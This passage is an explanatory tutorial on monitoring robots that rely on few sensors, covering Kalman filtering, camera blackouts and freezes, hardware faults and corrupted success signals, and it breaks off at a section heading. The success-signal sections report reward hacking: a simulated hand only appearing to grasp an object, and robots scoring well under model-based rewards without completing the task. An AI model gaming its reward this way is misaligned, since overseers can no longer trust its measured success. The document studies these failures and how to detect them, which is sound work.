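# Monitoring robots and other embodied AI systems that depend on few sensors

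## Sensors, state estimates and monitors: the basic ideas

A robot measures its surroundings with sensors and acts on them with motors. Embodied AI means any AI system that controls a physical body in this way, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. From the sensor readings, the robot computes a state estimate, which describes its own position and motion and the objects around it. The robot acts on this estimate, which can be no better than the readings used to compute it. A monitor is a process that observes the robot while it runs and raises an alarm when something appears wrong. It can compare independent sensors that measure the same thing, but if the robot relies on a single camera, a fault that misleads the robot may also mislead the monitor.

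Capable robots often have few sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of test tasks recalls visiting the robotics company Physical Intelligence and learning that its robots had no force sensing. They inserted keys and spread peanut butter using only camera images, though he had expected both tasks to require force sensing.

A robot arm that has to pick up a cup from a table can illustrate most of the ideas. A scene camera on a stand views the whole table from above, and a smaller wrist camera sits beside the gripper. Each of the arm's seven joints contains an encoder that measures how far the joint has turned, and an encoder in the gripper measures how far the fingers have closed. The encoders provide proprioception, the arm's sensing of its own body. The arm has no touch or force sensor.

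### Once round the loop

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes a robot's work as a closed loop. For the arm, one turn of the loop begins with two images and eight encoder readings. The software computes the gripper's position from the joint angles and the known lengths of the arm's segments, and the cup's position from the images. It then selects a movement, say four centimetres to the left and down. A controller converts that movement into motor commands, the motors move the arm, and the next images and angles give evidence of what happened.

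The loop is closed because each action changes the next readings. An arm that reaches for a cup may hide it from the scene camera, but a small push can reveal how the cup responds to force, which no still image shows. Gao and colleagues also point out that each sensor gives only partial information. An image gives evidence of an object's shape but leaves its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain. Encoders measure the arm, so they give no information about a cup it has not yet touched. The sensors also differ in speed and delay, so the software has to combine a recent joint angle with an older image.

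Estimation is necessary even with good sensors. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026), a tutorial on control theory, gives two reasons: readings contain errors, and they often cover only part of the state. Satellite positioning, for example, gives a vehicle's location but not the direction in which it points. Estimation makes up for these limits with two models. The system model describes how the state changes over time. The measurement model describes what reading a given state would produce, for instance where in the image the cup would appear if it stood in the middle of the table. The estimator works backwards from the actual reading to the state that would explain it.

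Li shows the value of the system model with the example of an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. If we know it is an aeroplane, it is now somewhere in east Asia. If we also know it has been flying west all that time, it is near Wuhan. Each fact narrows the range of possible locations without a new measurement.

An imprecise estimate is a different problem from a missing one. Li compares a vehicle that has an inaccurate speedometer with one that has no motion sensor. Speed and position are observable in the first vehicle, meaning that they can be inferred from the readings with some error, but they are unobservable in the second. When both of the arm's cameras go dark, the cup's position becomes unobservable too. The encoder readings still give the gripper's position, but no reading changes if a person moves the cup, so better software cannot recover the cup's position.

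### The Kalman filter: predict, then correct

The classic way to compute a state estimate is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960. It repeats two steps. In the prediction step, it uses the system model to move the old estimate forward in time and widens the margin of error because the model is imperfect. In the correction step, it moves the prediction part of the way towards a new sensor reading.

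How far it moves depends on how reliable the prediction and the reading are. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, give the correction for a single quantity. Let x₁ be the prediction and x₂ the reading, and let σ₁² and σ₂² be their variances, that is, the average squared size of their random errors. Then:

K = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

new estimate = x₁ + K (x₂ − x₁)

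new variance = (1 − K) σ₁²

The Kalman gain K lies between 0 and 1. When the prediction is uncertain and the sensor precise, K is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the reading. When the sensor is noisy, K is close to 0 and the estimate stays near the prediction. If the two errors are unrelated, a weighted average with weight K on the reading has variance (1 − K)²σ₁² + K²σ₂², and the formula above gives the K that minimizes it. As Pei and colleagues stress, even a poor sensor should therefore get some weight, unless one has no confidence in it.

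Suppose the arm is sliding the cup along the table, and the last estimate put the cup 40 cm from the table's left edge, with a variance of 1 cm². The arm pushes 5 cm to the right. The prediction is 45 cm, but the cup may have slipped against the fingers, so the filter adds 3 cm² to the variance, making it 4 cm². The scene camera now gives 48 cm, with a variance of 1 cm². The gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The new estimate is 45 + 0.8 × 3 = 47.4 cm, and its variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 cm², lower than the variance of either the prediction or the reading. In poor light the camera's variance might be 16 cm². The gain would then be 0.2, the estimate 45.6 cm and the variance 3.2 cm².

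The usual form of the filter rests on the assumptions that sensors have no systematic error and that the errors being combined are unrelated. Both assumptions matter a great deal for a robot with few sensors. Pei and colleagues note that averaging many readings from one device reduces random error but does not reduce a constant bias.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the scene camera's bracket has slipped, so that every reading is 3 cm too high and the cup is really at 45 cm. The filter still computes 47.4 cm, and the variance is still 0.8 cm² because its formula does not use the readings. If the cup stays where it is and the camera keeps giving 48 cm, the next correction moves the estimate to about 47.7 cm. The residual, which is the difference between the reading and its predicted value, falls from 3 cm to 0.6 cm and then to 0.3 cm. The estimate settles on the wrong position and its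 computed uncertainty shrinks, while the residual, the only visible sign of the fault, fades within a few steps.

A working filter for the arm would track many quantities at once and use matrices instead of single variances, but the logic is the same.

### Robots whose estimate is hidden in a network

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Unlike the Kalman filter, which stores one number for the cup's position and another for its uncertainty, a VLA model need not contain a separate entry for either. Whatever it has computed about the cup is spread across its activations, the thousands of intermediate values that its layers produce. Gao and colleagues caution against treating these activations as a full state estimate. For example, the VLA model OpenVLA combines features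 from two pretrained image networks, and such features may capture a cup's handle without identifying a grasp that would work.

Researchers can recover part of the implicit estimate with a linear probe. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the procedure for π0.5, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence. The researchers feed recorded robot runs through the network, store the activations at each layer, label each moment with the quantity of interest, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that reproduces the label. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) applies probes to all 33 hidden layers of OpenVLA, each of which yields 4,096 activations. The probes' targets are 224 true-or-false statements about objects, such as whether one is inside or to the left of another, and 12 about the current action, such as whether the gripper has grasped a given object.

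A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it to choose movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) calls this difference a grounding gap. A monitor that reads "cup grasped" from the activations may therefore have found a fact that does not affect what the arm does next. The readout also lacks the running error variance that a Kalman filter keeps.

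General-purpose language models now control robots too. Earlier models broke a task into steps and left the movements to other software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, sets exact gripper positions itself but pauses for seconds between movements, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. By November, two language models led the robot-control index in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every dedicated robot model.

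*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested nine language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a head camera. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

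### Situational awareness

A robot needs more than an estimate of positions to know what is going on. In 1995, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situational awareness by three levels, which also apply to robots. Perception is registering the relevant elements, such as a cup at 47 cm and an open gripper. Comprehension is understanding what they mean for the task, for example that this is the cup in the instruction and that it stands close to the table's edge. Projection is forecasting what happens next, for example that the gripper will push the cup off if it keeps its present course.

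Each level depends on the one below. If the scene camera misplaces the cup by 3 cm, even a flawless model will forecast from the wrong position. A stronger model therefore does not by itself make up for a weak sensor.

Writers on AI safety also use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. In robot monitoring, the phrase has Endsley's meaning. A robot can have a lot of one kind of awareness and none of the other.

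### Fault, wrong estimate, failure

Faults, wrong estimates and failures are different things, though people tend to merge them when they say that "the sensor failed" after the arm drops a cup. A fault is a defect in a sensor, its mounting, its data link or its software, such as the slipped camera bracket. A wrong estimate is a computed state that does not match the world, such as a cup position of 48 cm when the cup is at 45 cm. A failure is the bad result, such as the gripper closing on air or knocking the cup over.

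A fault does not always cause a failure. The bracket may slip while the arm is parked, or the gripper may be wide enough to grasp the cup despite an error of half a centimetre. Failures can also occur without a fault. If someone moves the cup just after the camera takes its picture, the estimate is wrong even though every component is working properly. Gao and colleagues use a missed grasp to illustrate that an outcome does not identify its cause: the position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, and telling these apart requires evidence from each component.

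The distinction also determines how early a monitor can raise an alarm. A monitor that looks for the slipped bracket may warn before the arm moves, while one that looks for failed grasps can respond only once the grasp is going wrong, and it needs a reliable sign of failure. The gripper's encoder helps a little. If the fingers close completely, they are holding nothing, but if they stop halfway, they may be holding the cup securely or by the rim.

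### Monitor, controller and safeguard

The controller moves the arm as decided. It compares the joint angles with their targets many times a second and adjusts the motors to close the gap. It cannot check whether the targets make sense. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of what makes robots fit for use, observes that a stable controller may faithfully carry out an unsafe objective. If the cup's position is wrongly estimated as 48 cm, the controller brings the gripper precisely to 48 cm and measures no error, because the gripper has reached its target.

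A monitor checks for this kind of mistake but does not control movement itself. Its alarm has an effect only if it triggers a fallback (a simpler behaviour such as slowing down or holding still) or if a person responds in time.

A physical safeguard limits harm regardless of what the software computes. A fence keeps people out of the arm's reach, a mechanical stop blocks a joint from turning too far, and an emergency button cuts the motors' power. A fence works just as well when both cameras fail, but it doesn't protect the cup. Some safeguards rely on a sensor, which can also fail. A light curtain, for example, stops the machine when someone breaks its beam. Anyone writing a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to establish separately what each of these layers contributes.

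### What "few sensors" means

The arm has ten sensing devices (two cameras and eight encoders), but what matters is how many channels they provide. A channel is a stream of readings or feedback that can fail independently of the others. Several devices that share a weakness count as one channel for that weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists shared software, communication, calibration and power as the usual links between supposedly redundant parts. An event that disables several sensors or safeguards at once is called a common-cause failure.

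Suppose both cameras locate the cup with a variance of 1 cm² and their errors are unrelated. Combining them with the formula above halves the variance to 0.5 cm². Now suppose both cameras rely on one calibration file that is off by 3 cm. The combined estimate is also off by 3 cm, but the filter still computes a variance of 0.5 cm². A monitor that compares the cameras finds nothing wrong because they share the same error and still agree.

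The count also depends on which quantity is being estimated. All eight encoders measure the arm, so before contact they add no channel for the cup's position. The wrist camera is only partly independent of the encoders. Its image shows where the cup is relative to the wrist, and to convert that into a position on the table, the software needs the wrist's own position, which it computes from the encoders. A faulty shoulder encoder therefore shifts both the gripper's estimated position and the wrist camera's estimate of the cup's position. Only the scene camera can then reveal the error. If the room lights go out, neither camera can locate the cup.

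## How corrupted feedback makes a robot fail

A robot's feedback is corrupted when the readings or success signals it receives do not match the world. A defective sensor can cause this, but so can a working camera after someone bumps its stand. The form of the corruption matters more for control than its cause, because the form determines how an error spreads from the reading to the robot's estimate and movement, and whether it leaves detectable signs along the way.

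### The forms of corruption

Sometimes sensor data is missing. If the scene camera stops delivering images and the software detects this, the Kalman filter skips its correction step and only predicts. In the earlier example, each push adds 3 cm² to the variance of the cup's position, so three pushes without a camera raise it from 0.8 to 9.8 cm². The estimate gets worse, but its computed uncertainty also grows, so the software can stop the arm when the uncertainty reaches a limit its designers chose. Missing data becomes a problem when the software does not detect the gap and processes an all-black image as though it showed the table.

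Frozen data are harder to handle, since an old image looks like a valid one. Suppose the camera freezes with the cup at 48 cm and the arm keeps pushing the cup 5 cm at a time, to 53, 58 and 63 cm. At each step the filter predicts the move, but the stale reading then pulls the estimate back, so the estimate stalls at about 49 cm while the calculated variance is still 0.8 cm². The residual stays at 5 or 6 cm as long as the arm keeps pushing. But if the arm pauses, the prediction stops moving too, the estimate settles on the old reading and the residual shrinks toward zero.

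The slipped camera bracket caused a constant bias, which makes the residual jump once and then no longer shows in it. A slow drift does not cause a jump. Suppose the bracket sags so that each reading is 0.1 cm further off than the last. After thirty readings, a filter with a gain of 0.8 gives an estimate that is 3 cm wrong, but its residual is only 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.13 cm, well below the camera's ordinary error of 1 cm.

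Delayed feedback causes a position error equal to the robot's speed multiplied by the delay. If the gripper moves at 20 cm per second and the image is a tenth of a second old, the gripper is 2 cm from where the image shows it. The error changes sign when the arm reverses and disappears when the arm stops, so a calibration check with a parked arm will miss it. Software can compensate for a known delay by comparing each image with the estimated gripper position at the moment the camera took it. If the image's time stamp is wrong, the compensation itself adds error.

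Miscalibration means the software uses the wrong numbers to convert good readings or commands. If it has the angle between camera and arm wrong by 10 degrees, a 30 cm movement ends about 5 cm off target, but a 3 cm movement ends only half a centimetre off. A robot that looks again during the movement can therefore remove most of the error.

A false success signal marks an unfinished task as done. This affects what the robot does next or what it learns, but not its estimate of its position.

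### Wrong time stamps on Mars

On its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity navigated using camera images with wrong time stamps, as its chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. Ingenuity estimated its position, velocity and orientation by adding up acceleration and rotation measurements from an inertial sensor. Small errors accumulate quickly in such a sum, so the software corrected the estimate using a downward-looking camera that took 30 images per second. For each image, it used the time stamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples seen moments earlier should appear, then corrected the estimate using the difference between their predicted and actual locations in the image.

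About 54 seconds into Ingenuity's flight, a glitch in the image pipeline lost a single image. The gap of one thirtieth of a second would have done little harm, but every later image arrived with an inaccurate time stamp. At the helicopter's planned ground speed of 4 metres per second, a timing error of one frame amounts to 13 centimetres of apparent displacement at every correction. The software kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the controller used the result to adjust its inputs 500 times a second. Since the false error depended on the helicopter's motion, each manoeuvre to remove it created a new one. Ingenuity swung back and forth, rolling and pitching by more than 20 degrees.

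Ingenuity still landed safely, about 5 metres from the intended spot. NASA credits the controller's wide stability margin, which let it tolerate timing errors, and the engineers' decision to have the helicopter ignore camera images in the last part of the descent. Once it ignored them, the oscillation stopped. Ingenuity flew better without its camera for those few seconds, but it could not have flown the whole route that way because its inertial estimate would have drifted.

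### Black images and frozen images

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison of missing and frozen images in learned robots. They tested two VLA models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a Franka Panda arm with a scene camera and a wrist camera. They trained each model once with proprioception and once without. In each test they corrupted only one camera, starting either at the beginning of the episode or shortly after the gripper had closed. A blackout replaced the image with black pixels, and a freeze repeated the image from the moment the fault began.

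With normal images and proprioception, π0.5 and GR00T succeeded in 93% and 99% of 450 episodes. When the scene camera's image was replaced with black, success fell to 28.9% for π0.5 and 51.6% for GR00T. With a black wrist camera image, it fell to about 13% and 12%. Frozen images reduced success further, to between 5.8% and 9.3% for the scene camera and to 3.6% or less for the wrist camera.

Most of these episodes fail, but in different ways. Suh and colleagues also recorded whether the arm displaced an object other than the target by more than 2 cm, whether a contact force stayed above 100 newtons for five consecutive steps (a quarter of a second), whether a joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit, and whether the arm dropped the target. The table gives their results for π0.5 with proprioception, as percentages of 150 episodes from one group of tasks. The first four columns of figures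 cover faults from the start, and the last two cover faults after the gripper closed.

| Camera input | Success | Other object moved | Sustained high force | Joint over speed limit | Success, late fault | Target dropped, late fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 1.3 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 2.0 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
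| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 2.0 |

When the wrist camera's image was black, the arm touched something other than its target in 1.4% of time steps, slightly less than with normal vision. When the image was frozen, it did so in 19.5%. GR00T's joint speeds showed the same contrast. With a wrist camera fault from the start of the episode, a joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3% of episodes under blackout and 82.0% under freezing. GR00T's success rates alone, 8% under blackout and 0% under freezing, would not have revealed this difference.

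The movement commands suggest why a frozen image is more dangerous. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of the commands during a freeze with their direction under normal vision, using a cosine that is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For the first 20 steps after the wrist camera's image froze, the median was 0.99 or 1.00, so the arm began just as it normally would. Between steps 50 and 79, the median was −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T, so the commands no longer had any useful relation to the correct ones. A frozen image keeps showing the gripper short of the cup, so the network keeps moving the gripper forward, past the point where it would have stopped with a live image.

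A black image resembles nothing in the training data, and the models mostly moved less when they received one. π0.5's average command shrank from 0.76 to 0.58 when the scene camera went black, but only to 0.71 when it froze. Smaller movements cannot be the whole explanation, though. With wrist faults, π0.5's commands were about equally large under blackout (0.67) and freezing (0.65), yet freezing caused far more contact, so the direction of movement must matter too. The timing is consistent with this. When a wrist fault began after the gripper had closed, π0.5 exceeded its joint speed limits more often under freezing than under blackout, but only after the first 50 steps.

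Blackout poses a different danger, because the models switched more often between opening and closing the gripper and sometimes lost their grasp. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper closed, π0.5 dropped the target in 4.0% of episodes under blackout and 2.0% under freezing, and GR00T in 6.7% and 4.0%. These differences are only three or four episodes in 150, which is weak evidence, and when the scene camera failed, freezing led to more drops than blackout. The difference was clear without proprioception, where π0.5 dropped the target in 28.7% of episodes under blackout and 6.7% under freezing, and GR00T in 42.7% and 6.7%.

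### What proprioception can replace

Those drop rates show one use of proprioception, since finger positions are the best remaining evidence that the gripper is holding something when the wrist image is black. Proprioception also raised the success rate under blackout, for example from 12.7% to 23.3% for π0.5 with a black scene camera, but it did little for the success rate under freezing.

Suh and colleagues then removed only parts of the picture. When they hid the arm's links and the gripper's palm from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of episodes without proprioception and 63.3% with it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded in 2.7% of episodes and GR00T in none, with or without proprioception. Like the encoders of the cup-grasping arm, proprioception can replace visual information about the robot but not about the objects.

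The scene camera still showed the objects in that last test, but the models failed to use that information. A further test helps explain why. The researchers shifted the target by 3 cm in only one camera's image and measured how far π0.5's command moved towards the new position. When the gripper was within 6 cm of the target, shifting the target in the wrist image moved the command 87% of the way, while shifting it in the scene image moved the command 3%. At 24 to 40 cm, the figures were 61% and 38%. A robot with two working cameras may therefore depend on one of them for the final approach, and counting its cameras would not reveal that dependence.

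Proprioception can add to the harm. When the wrist camera was frozen from the start, π0.5 made unintended contact in 19.5% of steps with proprioception and 12.6% without it. Its success rate was near zero in both cases.

Suh and colleagues repeated part of the work on a real WidowX arm controlled by π0.5, which had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. With proprioception, the arm succeeded ten times with normal images, nine times with a black scene camera, five times with a frozen scene camera, and never with a black or frozen wrist camera. In two of the nine successful blackout trials, it touched something it should not have. Without proprioception, it failed every trial with a faulty scene camera. Ten trials leave wide margins (nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%), so the hardware results are stronger evidence for the importance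 of the wrist camera than for the ranking of scene faults. In simulation, freezing had caused the arm to approach its joint limits, but the joint measurements from the real arm did not consistently show this.

### Two repairs and their side effects

Training with faults can protect a robot against some faults but not others. Suh and colleagues blacked out the scene camera in a fifth of π0.5's training samples, and success with a black scene camera rose from 22% to 94%. The training also helped, though less, when the scene camera froze. Success rose from 2.7% to 53%, and the share of episodes with a displaced bystander object fell from 25.3% to 6.0%. Success with a frozen wrist camera stayed at zero. Blacking out the wrist camera in training raised it to 30%, but only when the model also had proprioception. Without proprioception, success remained at zero, the share of steps with excessive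 joint speed fell from 2.93% to 0.39%, and the share with unintended contact rose from 5.91% to 9.98%.

The second remedy needs no retraining. When the software detects an all-black image or an exact repeat of the previous one, it replaces the network's internal encoding of that image with the average encoding of normal images. When the scene camera was frozen from the start, this raised π0.5's success rate from 6% to 68%, and the arm displaced fewer objects. With a black scene camera, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of episodes with a displaced object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. With a black wrist camera, success did not improve and contact increased by about two percentage points. When the wrist camera went black around the moment of grasping, the replacement reduced successes from 115 to 76 out of 150.

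Suh and colleagues suggest a possible explanation in which a black image suppresses movement, which limits contact. The average encoding may work as a valid observation and restore movement, but it contains no current information about where things are. If that is right, any repair that restores movement in a robot that has lost part of its vision needs to be tested for contact and displaced objects as well as for success.

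### Hardware faults, visible and invisible

Even when a robot's images are fresh and sharp, its hardware may no longer match the hardware it learned on. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the LIBERO tasks fixed and changed the robot in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity. They ran nine VLA models for 881,500 episodes in total.

Six of the changes are visible in the images: the scene camera's orientation, position and field of view, the wrist camera's mount, the position of the arm's base, and the height of the table. Worn or oversized gripper pads are visible only in close-up views from the wrist camera. The remaining four leave the image unchanged for any given position of the arm and objects: an error in the calibration between camera and arm, commands that come out too strong or too weak, a control loop that runs at the wrong rate, and noise in the arm's reported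 pose (the position and orientation of its hand).

The pooled success rate across the eight models that ran all the tasks fell from 93% on the normal robot to 91%, 85%, 77%, 59% and 51% at the five levels. At the middle level, moving the scene camera reduced success the most, to 45%. Large invisible faults were just as destructive. A calibration error of 25 degrees reduced success to 28%, the lowest figure of any change at the highest level. Running the control loop at 5 instead of 20 cycles per second reduced it to 15%.

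The slow control loop shows how a fault can spread without affecting a sensor. At the normal rate, the arm completes only about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrives, and the models have learned to command larger movements than they need. At 5 cycles per second, the arm completes about 64%, so it overshoots. In one replayed sequence, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. Cui and colleagues tested two fixes on the model OpenVLA-OFT. Allowing four times as long to finish the task raised its success rate to only 21% of normal, whereas supplying fresh images at the usual intervals raised it to 80%. The movement error caused most of its harm because the arm moved for too long between images.

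Delay was even more harmful. When commands took effect 400 milliseconds late, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 1%. The final score excludes delay because software around the model can remove it by waiting until the arm has settled and then planning again. This fix depends on objects staying where they are while the arm waits, as they do in LIBERO, so it would be less useful with a person in the scene.

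Training on varied images protected only against the kinds of faults in the training data. OFT-Plus is a version of OpenVLA-OFT with additional training on visual disturbances. With a displaced scene camera, it succeeded in 79% of episodes, compared with 59% for the original, but with a calibration error the two performed about equally, at 66% and 67%. The same calibration error barely reduced X-VLA's success rate. X-VLA outputs the absolute position that the hand should reach, so each new command can correct the remaining error. Most of the other models output a small movement from the current position, so their errors can accumulate. However, X-VLA was also trained differently and was among the models most sensitive to a displaced camera, so the comparison does not establish why it tolerated the calibration error.

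### Why the same noise was harmless in one place

Noise in the reported arm pose had no measurable effect at the middle level, with pooled success at 93.1%, against 93.2% normally. Cui and colleagues added noise only to the copy of the pose that went to the VLA model, so the controller still received the original pose. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that proprioception matters.

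Three of the nine models never read that copy. OpenVLA-OFT reads it but relies mainly on the images to locate the arm. The strongest noise changed its first command by only about 7% of a typical command's size. X-VLA was the exception. It needs the reported pose to compute its absolute targets, and it fell from 98% to 78% at the highest noise level.

The researchers then added the same noise to the position estimate used by OpenVLA-OFT's controller. Noise of 5 mm changed nothing, but success fell to 89% at 1 cm and 47% at 2 cm. When the same 2 cm of noise affected only the position reported to the model, success was 96%. The controller adds each requested movement to its own estimate of where the hand is, so a 2 cm error in that estimate puts the hand 2 cm off target, whatever the cameras show. A faulty encoder on a real arm would corrupt both the reported position and the controller's estimate.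 As Cui and colleagues acknowledge, the harmless result from corrupting the report alone therefore understates the danger of the real fault.

The result also holds only while the cameras work. Suh and colleagues found that proprioception helps most when an image has gone black. Together, the two studies suggest that a fault in the reported pose could go unnoticed for a long time and first cause harm when a camera fails.

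### The success signal as a channel

Robots also receive feedback on whether they have completed a task. A success detector may end one step of a plan and start the next. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error from a score called the reward. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, to increase that reward. Either signal can fail even when every sensor works.

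An early example comes from a method of learning from human judgement, described by Christiano, Leike and colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People choose the better of two short clips, and a model learns from their choices to predict the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The camera worked properly, but its single view gave the evaluators no reliable evidence of depth. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene as depth cues.

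Everitt and colleagues formally defined the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) as learning to optimize the true reward from reward data that may be corrupt. They considered it harder than learning from noisy rewards because systematic errors, unlike noise, do not average out.

If a detector makes random errors, passing a real success with probability t and a failure with probability f, then success earns t − f more than failure on average, and learning still moves in the right direction as long as that difference is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors in the training of language models, reports that random errors slow learning or lower its final level, and that learning stops or collapses once the detector is no better than chance. Systematic errors have a different effect because a policy that comes across one can repeat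 the behavior that triggers it. In one experiment in the review, training collapsed in five of ten runs after the model had found outputs that its judge wrongly accepted, and 88% of the false passes were empty answers.

In *SOLE-R1* (2026), Schroeder, Weng and colleagues trained robots on rewards from general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The robots soon learned behaviour that scored well without accomplishing the task, and the researchers attribute the models' scoring errors partly to incomplete views of the scene. *Robometer* (2026) reports that RoboReward, a model built to score robot videos, often gave the maximum score when the robot handled an object other than the target bowl.

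### When success and failure rise together

A robot's success rate can rise even when its reward is false. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward from Robometer, a scoring model introduced in the paper of the same name. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong openings barely changed.

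The policies showed the same pattern on a real Franka arm, in 120 trials each. The untrained policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the one trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and the one trained on the simulator's record in 10.0%. The success rate had risen under both rewards.

Robometer had also passed a standard accuracy test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Most failures in the test were clumsy attempts that opened nothing, which were easy to tell apart from a success. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

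Luo and colleagues explain the joint rise with a known result about training that seeks a high score r while a penalty of strength β holds the policy close to its initial behaviour. The best policy under that trade-off changes the frequency of each possible run as follows:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(r/β)

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all runs. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all runs together 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Successes and wrong-drawer failures should therefore both become more common, and the remaining failures less common. If β is set to 0.5 for illustration and every run is given the average score of its kind, the formula gives an increase from 17% to 30% for successes and from 14% to 23% for wrong-drawer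 failures. In the actual training, they rose to 27% and 25%.

The rule requires only runs of the untrained policy, so it can serve as a check before training. Someone labels a few hundred runs, and the reward is suspect if wrong-object failures score above the runs they could replace. The check was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, and in seven they had made the prediction in advance. To repair the reward, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place after each simulated run, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and on the real arm wrong openings fell to 10.8% with no loss of success. The repair needs a simulator that can reset the scene, so it cannot be used when training takes place entirely on hardware.

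### False success while the robot works

False success signals also cause problems outside training. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studied systems in which a language model issues commands one at a time and a success detector decides when to move on. The researchers made the detector wrong at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of its checks. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success did far more harm than missed successes, probably because the planner went on to the next command before the last one was finished. In the cup example, the arm would begin to pour with no cup in place. A missed success usually cost only time, because the next check could correct it. That correction depends on errors being independent from one check to the next, but a real detector that misjudges a scene once is likely to misjudge it again a moment later.

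A false success can also enter the data used to train later robots. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot on two tasks, passing a cube from one hand to the other and inserting a peg. Bedi disturbed the objects' positions and friction, kept only the episodes that the robot's own check had logged as successes using joint data alone, and tested which sensor data could reveal the false successes. In the cube task, a detector using joint velocities found 97% of them. In the peg task, joint velocities revealed only 65%, while a camera image revealed 94%.

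Bedi regards the joint-data figures as upper limits because they rest on differences of about one part in a thousand, which a noiseless simulator can resolve but real encoders probably cannot. A peg that looks seated but isn't leaves almost no trace in the arm's joint data. Detectors that use a camera also have to learn to recognize such near misses. *PAKT* (2026), which presents a method for teaching robots by physical guidance, deliberately included incomplete insertions and contact with the wrong slot among the failures used to train its success detector, and reports that this reduced false positives.

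## Detecting a fault by comparing a reading with a prediction

A monitor can detect some corrupted feedback from the signal alone, without any model of the robot or its surroundings. Five such checks take a few lines of code each and make a sensible first layer for any monitor.

| Check | Raises an alarm when | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | no message arrives within a set time | missing data, a broken link | old or wrong data that arrives on schedule |
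| Time stamp | the stamp is too old, skips or runs backwards | delays, lost or reordered messages | delays behind a wrong stamp |
| Permitted range | the value is physically impossible | disconnected sensors, black images (by their brightness) | wrong values within the range |
| Permitted rate of change | the value changes faster than the object could move | jumps and spikes | slow drift, constant bias |
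| Repeated frames | an image matches the last one in every pixel | frozen images | frozen images that other software has altered slightly |

The check for repeated frames relies on image noise. Two successive pictures from a live camera almost never match in every pixel, even when nothing in the scene moves, so an exact match is strong evidence that the feed has frozen. The check doesn't work for a joint encoder, which correctly gives the same angle repeatedly while the arm is parked. A repeated angle is suspicious only while the motor is turning.

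The rate check depends on knowing how fast things can move. If the scene camera's bracket slips by 3 cm between two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart, the cup appears to move at 90 cm per second, and a limit of 50 cm per second would catch the slip. The same limit would also flag a cup that someone has knocked. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) uses such a limit to help separate real changes from sensor faults and data-link errors. Its software removes outliers in a separate step before the filter and records each one as an event to be explained. Some other filters only give an odd reading less weight, which leaves no event to investigate.

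A constant bias, a slow drift and a calibration error can pass all five checks, because a cup at 48 cm is as plausible as a cup at 45 cm.

### The residual and its expected size

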